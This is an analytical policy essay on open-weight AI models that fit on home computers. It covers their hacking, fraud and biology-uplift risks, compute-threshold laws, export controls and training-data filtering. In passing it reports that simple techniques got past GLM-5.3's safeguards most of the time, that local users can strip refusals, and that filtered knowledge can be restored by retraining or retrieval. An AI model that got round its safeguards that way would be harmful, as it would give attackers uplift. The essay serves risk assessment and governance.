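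Laptops will take longer. Gemma 4 12B takes up about 6.7 GB at 4 bits, so it suits a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Towards AI's *TAI #208* gives its score on the Artificial Analysis index as 29, compared with 39 for the 31-billion-parameter version. The 12B model solved 18% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench Hard, half the larger model's 36%. Shrinking a model from 31 billion parameters to 12 billion takes 1.4 halvings, which is about five months at the densing law's pace and eight at the slower rate of one halving every six months. If a gaming card could run a Mythos-level model in spring 2027, an ordinary laptop could do so by the end of that year. If a 31-billion-parameter model could reach that level but a 12-billion-parameter model never could, the laptop forecast would be wrong and the gaming card forecast would be unaffected.

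## What harm can models on consumer hardware do?

If the frontier lag holds, a gaming card could run a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview in 2027. The danger would depend on what the model let people do that they can't already do. Most of the evidence is about hacking, because government institutes and security companies have repeatedly tested open-weight models on it. Nearly all the models they tested are too large for a home computer, so the results mainly show what may reach home computers later.

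### Hacking with the largest open-weight models

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks and five attempts at each. The easiest tasks suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest suit specialists with over ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

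AISI also let the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Across both kinds of test, open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also warns that the lag would grow again if open models don't repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which they may not.

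CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise rates the model as equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking. In its scores, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview varies greatly by field.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
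| Olympiad-level science (FrontierScience) | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 almost matched Mythos Preview on GPQA Diamond but scored little more than a third as high at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software.

Later open models have done better. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, through the same simulated network ten times. It finished all 32 steps once and reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench's 41 tasks, however, it never achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code, while leading models did so on about 20.

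GLM-5.3 followed in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular found it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges described in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests.

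Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, go further and liken GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits by itself to that of Mythos Preview. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. Barry's estimate suggests a lower level, since Mythos Preview had not yet been announced six to seven months before August.

The built-in refusals offer little protection. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Someone who runs a model on their own machine can remove the refusals altogether.

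None of these models fits on a gaming card. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and CAISI ran it on data-centre hardware at 8 bits per parameter. At that precision, it needs more memory than 23 top gaming cards have combined. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would still take 160 GB at 4 bits each. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3's predecessor already had a trillion.

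A home computer can run GLM-5.2 by reading most of the model from its drive, but it takes days or months to write a million tokens. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each network attack. Many of those tokens are probably earlier text that the model rereads, which is faster than writing new text. Even so, a network attack would take a very long time on a home computer, so most attackers would rent a server.

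### Hacking with home-sized models

Researchers have paid much less attention to models that fit on consumer hardware than to larger ones. *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security* (McGrath, 2026) cites a survey of research on AI hacking in which only about a quarter of the papers tested local or small models. Most used GPT-4 or a similar model.

*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) describes a small test of several models on ten scenarios built around security flaws that Lebovic's team had found, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so no model could have learned the answers in training. Each model had to find and exploit the flaw by itself, using at most 5 million tokens in one version of the test and 25 million in another.

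Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, beat Claude Opus 4.6 in some of the scenarios. It also outperformed a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, which did far worse than its public benchmark scores suggested. The previous generation of small Qwen models could not complete the test.

Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the 35-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming graphics card and generates around 100 tokens a second. If it had to generate every token in the budget, the smaller budget would take about 14 hours and the larger one just under three days. The compression might lower its score somewhat.

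Ten scenarios are too few to rank the models, because one success or failure moves the average by ten points. The scenarios also came from one team's discoveries and may not resemble the flaws that criminals look for. Lebovic does not consider the small model a replacement for Opus.

The security company SRLabs ran the same Qwen model on a Mac laptop to look for flaws in program code. The model's findings were almost comparable to those of frontier models in the cloud, but only when other software guided the work. The best results came from pairing the laptop model with a cloud model that never saw the code. Companies use such reviews to protect themselves, but attackers need the same skill to find a way into their systems.

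Attacking a whole network takes many more steps than finding one flaw, and small models struggled with the harder multi-step tasks in the terminal tests by Suvarna and colleagues. If home models trail the frontier by a year in hacking, as they do in general ability, they should match Opus 4.6 at hacking in about February 2027. Lebovic's result suggests they can exploit some individual flaws well before then, but the evidence on long tasks suggests it will be longer before they can carry out complete attacks.

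### Fraud and propaganda

Deceiving people takes a less capable model. Puri collected experiments in which models small enough to run at home already did this well. Open models with as few as 7 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop, were more persuasive on political questions than a human comparison group and as persuasive as many larger models. People asked to identify faces made by an image model with under a billion parameters were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did about as well at identifying synthetic speech, which came from even smaller models.

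Puri then estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat four well-known campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. One was an email fraud that took more than $46 million from the network-equipment company Ubiquiti in 2015. Another was a network of automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. The other two were phone fraud with cloned voices and the mass production of fake nude images for extortion.

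He broke each campaign down into the texts, images and recordings it needed, and measured how much computation each one took on a V100, an older data-centre card. The historical records lack many details, so he repeated the calculation with random combinations of message count, message length, duration and model size. He then widened the range tenfold in each direction to allow for work he had not counted and for more efficient software.

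For every campaign, a single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could cover a large part of this range. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates. A rough check supports this. Puri's largest version of the email fraud has 25,000 emails of 500 tokens each, or 12.5 million tokens. A home computer that writes 40 tokens a second would need about three and a half days to generate them, and the simulated campaign lasts at least 15 days.

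The simulation shows that a lack of computing power would not stop such a campaign, but it doesn't show that the campaign would succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough. He also assumes that the email fraudsters already control accounts inside the company, which may well be the hardest part. Similarly, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that political influence takes an audience and access to a platform as well as text.

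The clearest real case of harm from a local model is DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The original 2019 version used a lightweight image model that ran on ordinary hardware. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times in the first week, and copies kept circulating after the original source closed. The role of local models in other crimes is less clear. American companies and individuals lost $2.9 billion to business email fraud in 2023, and the FBI named generative AI as a key driver, but investigators rarely learn which model the criminals used.

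### A laboratory trial with beginners

Biological weapons are a main reason for concern about small models, because a single successful attack could kill so many people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to produce a virus. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks without human guidance. Half could use the internet but no AI models. The other half could also use, with safety filters off, the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, none of which runs on a home computer.

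The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% interval for the AI group's success rate divided by the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

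Other results point to a modest benefit. On the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. A statistical model that pools all the tasks gives an estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, though the uncertainty range includes no effect.

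In the records, the models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often got specific genetic sequences and materials wrong. People in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

Home models now have roughly the general ability that frontier models had in mid-2025, but they know fewer rare facts, so they would probably help beginners no more than the models in this trial did. This is reassuring only for now, because home models will keep following the frontier, and newer frontier models may be much more useful in a laboratory.

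AI has made a larger difference to written work. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 34% of the AI group would have. The study did not test whether anyone could carry out the plan.

### Will hacking reach small models before biology?

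These results suggest that small models should become able to cause harms that depend on skill, such as hacking, sooner than harms that depend on rare facts and hands-on practice. This is a hypothesis, because no experiment described here tests the same small models on both kinds of harm.

Li found that models of a fixed size have improved quickly on reasoning tests and hardly at all on rare facts. Hacking suits the way developers train models, because a computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a test system worked, so a model can practise millions of times. The same quick check lets a model on a home computer keep trying until something works. In a laboratory, by contrast, an attempt can take days, uses up materials and may fail without anyone learning why.

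But a lack of rare facts may not be much of an obstacle. A model that runs on a gaming card can store many of them and look up others. In the laboratory trial, all the participants had internet access, and almost all still failed. Most of them probably lacked practical technique, which neither a larger memory nor a search engine supplies.

The planning study raises another problem for the hypothesis. If people with AI wrote much better plans than people with a search engine, the AI must have helped them select and combine information, which is a skill. Small models have been gaining such skills quickly. With a collection of papers to search, a home model might therefore help plan biological work about as early as it helps with hacking, though it would probably be worse at noticing what a published method leaves out.

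In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was close to the frontier in science but far behind at building exploits, which also seems to contradict the hypothesis. This is weak evidence, because the science questions have short, checkable answers, most models now score near the top on them, and GLM-5.2 is too large to reveal much about the effect of size. Still, hacking requires more than one skill. Advanced exploits depend on detailed knowledge of particular software, and attacks on networks depend on persistence over many steps, which small models lack.

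The part of the hypothesis about hands-on practice holds up best. Models on home computers should first become able to find and exploit single software flaws, and to some extent they already can. They may help with written plans in biology sooner than the hypothesis implies, but should take longer to carry out complete network attacks or give useful guidance at the laboratory bench. Researchers could test this by giving these models both hacking tasks and laboratory troubleshooting questions, with and without search, and finding the date when frontier models first scored as well on each.

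### Where does a danger threshold lie?

CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it substantially weakens an obstacle between a particular person or group and a particular harm. A state laboratory has already overcome most of these obstacles, while a novice still faces all of them, and a model can help with some of those that remain. The same model can therefore be over the danger threshold for one user and far below it for another, so no test score marks the threshold by itself.

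Kimi K3 got all the way through the simulated network once. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if somebody directs it and gives it initial access. It would save a professional hacker perhaps 20 hours of work and give a beginner an ability they never had. But the simulated network had no defenders, set off no alarms and contained a deliberate way through, so success there overstates what the model could do to a well-run company.

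The threshold also depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. A model that succeeds in one run out of ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent runs. This matters when the attacker can easily repeat runs and nobody notices the failures. If each attempt takes three months and a laboratory, the attacker needs a model that is usually right.

How much a model helps also depends on what people can already use. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can find many of the same bugs as Mythos without such models. A weaker model on a gaming card may also add little to what an attacker can do by renting a server and running GLM-5.3, but it leaves no records with a hosting company. CSIS counts concealment among the things that can make a capability dangerous. Puri expects offline models to become more attractive to criminals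 because OpenAI has closed accounts that used its models for cyberattacks. A local model can therefore cross the threshold at a lower score than a hosted one.

Comparing each model only with the tools of its time can hide a gradual rise in risk. If every new home model raises a novice's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the one before, each release looks harmless, but after ten releases the chance has risen by 20 points. Evaluators should also compare new models with what was available at a fixed date, such as one before any capable open-weight model existed.

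Scale can matter more than skill, as a simple formula shows:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose a fraudster needs ten minutes to write a personal email, values that time at $3, and gets $2,000 from one recipient in 2,000. Each email brings in $1 on average, so the fraud isn't worth the effort. A home computer can write a 500-token email in about 12 seconds for a small fraction of a cent in electricity. The fraud is then profitable even if the model writes no better than the fraudster, in which case a test of persuasiveness would show no improvement.

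Speed matters similarly when defenders need time to react. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

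With biological weapons, the last term of the formula dominates. If a successful attack could kill a million people, raising the chance of success from one in a million to two in a million would add one expected death per attempt. No trial with 153 participants could detect a change that small. A result like that of Hong and colleagues therefore can't show that a model is safe to release, though it can show that the model doesn't turn most beginners into competent virologists.

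## If small models level off, are rules based on training compute enough?

Suppose models small enough to run on home computers stop improving before they reach the danger threshold, and longer thinking, search and disk storage don't get them there. Then only large models would be dangerous, and training one or running it at a useful speed takes data-centre equipment. Regulators could watch the companies and data centres that have this equipment and leave alone the people who train or download small models.

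*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) argues that this kind of oversight could work because the size of a computing cluster limits how capable a model its owner can train and how many copies the owner can run. A government that controls access to the largest clusters can therefore monitor the most capable models and quickly limit the harm from one already in use. Most existing laws rely on a simpler tool, the compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply.

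### Six operations per parameter per token

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a dense model with 32 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, roughly what Alibaba used for Qwen3-32B, this gives:

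6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26, so this model is below both. It would have to be trained on 52 trillion tokens to reach the first and about 520 trillion to reach the second.

For a mixture-of-experts model, P is the number of active parameters, which makes a big difference to which models a threshold covers.

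| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7 × 10^23 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3 × 10^24 |
| Dense 32-billion-parameter model | 32 billion | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 7 × 10^24 |
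| Llama-3.1-405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 4 × 10^25 |

Kimi K2 is far too large to run on a gaming card, yet it took less than half as much compute to pretrain as the 32-billion-parameter model. If only very large models can be dangerous, training compute is a poor way to detect danger, because a developer can add many inactive parameters with little extra compute.

These figures leave out training done after pretraining. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry estimates that this later training took 10–20% of total training compute and that its share would grow. At 20%, the dense model's total would be 8.6 × 10^24, still below the EU threshold. The total would reach the threshold if later training made up about 31% of it.

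### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's (2025) guidelines set out which models belong in each. The lower tier normally begins at 10^23 training operations, about enough to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of text. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release the parameters under a free licence, without charging for the model, don't have to supply the documentation.

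The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Open-weight models are not exempt at this level. The Commission can also put a model in this tier if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, however little compute was used to train it.

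These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence. A home-sized model like the one in the example would be in the lower tier, and few of these duties would apply if its developer gave it away under a free licence.

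The United States has no federal law of this kind, but two states do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the 10^26 threshold, and no model small enough to run on a home computer comes near it.

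Congress could have overridden these laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December, three federal bills were under discussion, none of which would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

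- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organizations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original version, introduced in July, had duties that grew with the size of the developer and was aimed at a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
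- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against binding standards before the companies use or release them. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Hashim and colleagues don't mention any special rules for small or open-weight models in the three bills. All three are about advanced AI, so they probably wouldn't apply to most models small enough to run on home computers, unless the regulator's definition also covered a large developer's smaller models. For a large open-weight model, approval before release would be the most important safeguard, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

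### Does a teacher's compute count?

Distillation could defeat a compute threshold if a student model gained a large model's abilities and the compute used to train the large model didn't count toward the student's total. The EU guidelines largely allow this, because they list the training of a distillation teacher among the things developers may leave out. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) tells clients, contrary to the guidelines, that a distilled version must include the original's compute. That is right for a quantized copy, which starts from the original's parameters.

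If a developer trains a student on synthetic text that isn't public, the compute the teacher used to write it counts toward the student's total, even for text the developer threw away. For written solutions, this amount is tiny. R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so writing the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its students took about 3 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the dense model's total. Distillation with probabilities can take far more, because the teacher processes all the student's training text. A teacher with 100 billion active parameters would need 2 × 100 billion × 36 trillion, or about 7 × 10^24 operations. Under the guidelines, developers should, as a rule, count all compute that contributes to a model's abilities. If that includes the teacher's processing, it would double the student's total and take it past 10^25 operations.

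A company that distils its own model may have less room to avoid the rules. The European Commission treats everything a company does to a model after its main training run as part of that model's lifecycle, and cites distillation as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. A small version of a systemic-risk model might therefore carry the same duties as the original. It is less clear what happens when the small model had its own large training run. An outsider who fine-tunes somebody else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. By the formula above, DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B used about 0.02% of the original's training compute for each pass through the examples.

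New York's legislature tried to close this gap. In June 2025 it passed a version of the RAISE Act that also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. The EU guidelines give an example of a model that took 370,000 hours to train on NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chips, or 6.5 × 10^23 operations. At that rate and an assumed $2 an hour, training the dense 32-billion-parameter model from scratch would cost about $8 million, so the legislature's clause would have applied if the whole run had been distillation from a frontier model. But fine-tuning an existing model of that size on DeepSeek's 4 billion tokens would cost under $1,000 per pass through the data, so the clause would have missed this kind of distillation, which is the cheapest and most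 common.

### What happens as training gets cheaper

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper chips and better training methods. The access effect lets more people reach a given capability, because it costs less each year. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone get more for the same money, so the companies that spend most reach new capabilities first. They also encounter new dangers first, though they may not notice them without careful testing.

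Suppose a dangerous new capability takes 10^26 operations to train, and at first only five companies can afford that much. Then better methods cut the requirement to 10^25, so smaller companies can train a model with the same capability, while the five leaders use those methods to build something stronger. A compute threshold works well at first, since it covers a few companies that can afford to comply. After the better methods arrive, the compute needed for the original capability is only at the EU threshold and well below California's.

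If the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about 15 months. At the H100 rate above, 10^26 operations cost $114 million. The same capability would cost about $3 million two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. These dates are rough because the estimated saving is very uncertain.

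A plateau in small models would keep dangerous models off home computers, but more and more organizations could still afford to train large ones. The regulator's list would grow from a handful of companies to dozens or hundreds, and it would become more likely that one of them would publish a dangerous model's parameters. The data centres that run large models would then be easier to watch than the developers who train them.

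Pilz and colleagues also discuss a performance ceiling, but theirs applies to the leaders. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has improved them little since, so everyone else can catch up. Only a ceiling that applies to small models alone supports a policy of watching just the leaders.

### Chip export controls

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, mainly to China. These controls work best against very large training runs. At the H100 rate, a thousand chips would need six and a half years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand would need eight months. But a thousand chips could train the dense 32-billion-parameter model in less than six months. A company cut off from new chips can therefore still produce excellent models that run on home computers, and several of the best come from China.

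If small models level off, this limitation matters little, because the controls would still slow dangerous AI development. They would also limit the running of large models. Puri notes that American officials justified the controls by citing the risks of both training AI and running it at scale.

Enforcement is imperfect, though. In December 2026, members of Congress questioned NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it, Hashim and colleagues report. The access effect also weakens the controls, because each year the same number of smuggled or older chips can train a better model. In *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, Murray reports that the researchers behind the meek-models argument describe a brief "governance window" in which large organizations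 still have an advantage. They want regulators to use it to develop safety standards that also cover data, algorithms and safeguards.

Governments could respond by restricting weaker chips too. To see how this would affect ordinary users, Puri estimated the computation needed for five common tasks: recognizing objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls, detecting spam and training recommendation systems. Each needed more than any of the fraud and propaganda campaigns he had simulated, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop these tasks.

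### The case against counting compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute was already becoming a poor measure of danger in 2024. Their main example is California's SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Around the same time, OpenAI released o1, which improved through reinforcement learning and longer thinking instead of a much larger training run. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used too little compute to come under the bill. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both fields.

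This objection is serious even if home-sized models level off. A developer can use 3 × 10^24 operations to train a large model by distilling a frontier model, then run it with long reasoning on rented servers. The result might be as dangerous as a model that took ten times as much compute to train, but the law would not require anyone to test it because its developer would stay below both thresholds.

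It is also debatable how training compute should be counted. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a failed run twice after restarting it, and what happens when a model keeps learning after release. A harder case is a regulated model that invents a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a second model below the threshold. If states answer such questions differently, the same model could be regulated in one state and not in another, and companies would have a reason to stay just under the threshold. The EU guidelines settle some of these points and accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. A model estimated at 8.6 × 10^24 could therefore be above or below 10^25.

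Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, and its critics disagree about which way it should move. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The technology lobby group CCIA wanted a higher threshold and complained that a package of changes to the AI Act had missed the chance to raise it (Euronews, 2025). The amended act, adopted in May 2026, mainly dealt with other problems, such as missing technical standards and late preparations by national governments (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

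Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months since 2010, so the threshold would have to rise fourfold a year. If the aim is to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the threshold has to fall, by a factor of six a year on the estimate used above. Two thresholds that started equal would differ by a factor of 24 after one year. The EU defines systemic-risk models by reference to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. For biological weapons, the threshold should fall, because a pathogen doesn't become less dangerous when better models exist.

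### Could a better threshold solve this?

A falling threshold would soon reach ordinary models. If the EU's threshold fell sixfold a year, it would cover the dense 32-billion-parameter model in under three months and reach 10^23, the level of a one-billion-parameter model, in about two and a half years. If small models do level off, they would be safe at any level of training compute, so the law could exempt models below a certain total size and lower the threshold only for larger ones. It would then cover Kimi K2 but not the dense model, which fits on a home computer, even though both took a similar amount of compute to train. The case for this exemption would depend on how strong the evidence is that small models have levelled off.

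Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their rules would apply when a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing power passes a threshold, which would cover perhaps five to ten American firms. This avoids most of the arguments about counting, covers a big company's small models as well as its large ones, and leaves out hobbyists and universities. Its weakness is the access effect, since a company that spends little can eventually train what only the leaders could train before. California's law already combines both approaches, using compute to decide which models count and revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties.

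Capability-based thresholds address the danger more directly. A model that scored above a set level in hacking or biology tests would be regulated whatever its size. The Commission could do something like this with its power to designate models, and its guidelines allow for benchmarks in future. But these tests can only be run on a finished or nearly finished model, and by then a developer may have been using it internally for months. Researchers also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out.

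Compute is still useful as a first filter. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but prefers it for now because developers can easily calculate it from two numbers before training begins. Regulators can then test the models above the threshold and release the harmless ones from further duties, and EU law already lets developers argue that their model poses no systemic risk. Including too many models is therefore less dangerous than missing some, such as a distilled trillion-parameter model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. Adding a threshold for total parameters would catch many of these with almost no extra burden.

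A filter based on compute or size excludes small models from testing, so it can't reveal whether they have levelled off. Regulators would have to keep testing the best home-sized models for as long as they relied on small models not improving. Only a few models are the best of their size at any time, so AISI and CAISI could run the hacking tests they already use for large open-weight models on each new one.

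## If small models keep improving, can their spread be limited?

If home-sized models don't level off and are on course to reach the danger threshold, compute thresholds would miss most of them. Governments would have to act at some other point between when a developer collects the training text and when someone runs the finished model at home. Rules about training would have to bind only a few companies, far fewer than rules about use, which would have to bind everyone who owns a computer.

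### Leaving dangerous text out of training

Anyone who downloads a model can remove the safeguards its developer trained into it. Filtering the training text avoids part of this problem, because a user can't recover knowledge the model never had. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 biology documents with possible relevance to weapons. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern, and the strictest version of the filter removed the rest. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been removed in the last phase of training. The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

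The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of weapons-related biology, in which a model can't compare the possible answers. Their scores in other subjects did not drop. O'Brien and colleagues then retrained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, over ten times more than safeguards added after training.

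The retraining was cheap in absolute terms, taking 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining good text to be a bigger obstacle than computing time, since the documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce. Truly dangerous material should be even harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much an attacker would need.

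Developers may be able to make retraining harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much retraining to match an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Larger models may also lose more from filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford that found this in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. But all these models are much smaller than the 27-billion-parameter models that people run on gaming cards.

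Retrieval undoes much of the benefit of filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it, so the model adds little. This is only partly reassuring, because the study of written plans for recovering a virus suggests that AI also helps people select and combine what they find.

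Filtering training data suits biology better than hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Finding flaws in programs draws on the same skills as writing programs, so a developer probably can't filter out hacking without ruining the model's ability to program. Even in biology, useful documents often contain unwanted passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) therefore proposes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents.

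Filtering is the least objectionable control on this list because it costs little and requires nothing of users. But it only protects against misuse of models whose developers choose to filter, and someone looking for help with a weapon will pick the best model that wasn't filtered.

### Cutting off the teachers

Companies with frontier models can try to stop others from distilling them. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that outsiders were sending its Claude models large volumes of requests to extract their reasoning and abilities. The company now prevents users from editing conversation history, which had helped outsiders extract the reasoning, and separates its older and newer models more strictly. By that October, the federal government had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation or put the Chinese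 developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed foreign organizations.

Nobody has shown that such measures slow followers down, but a rough estimate of the delay is possible. Suppose losing access to a frontier teacher model triples the compute a follower needs, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of six each year. The follower would then make up the loss in about seven months.

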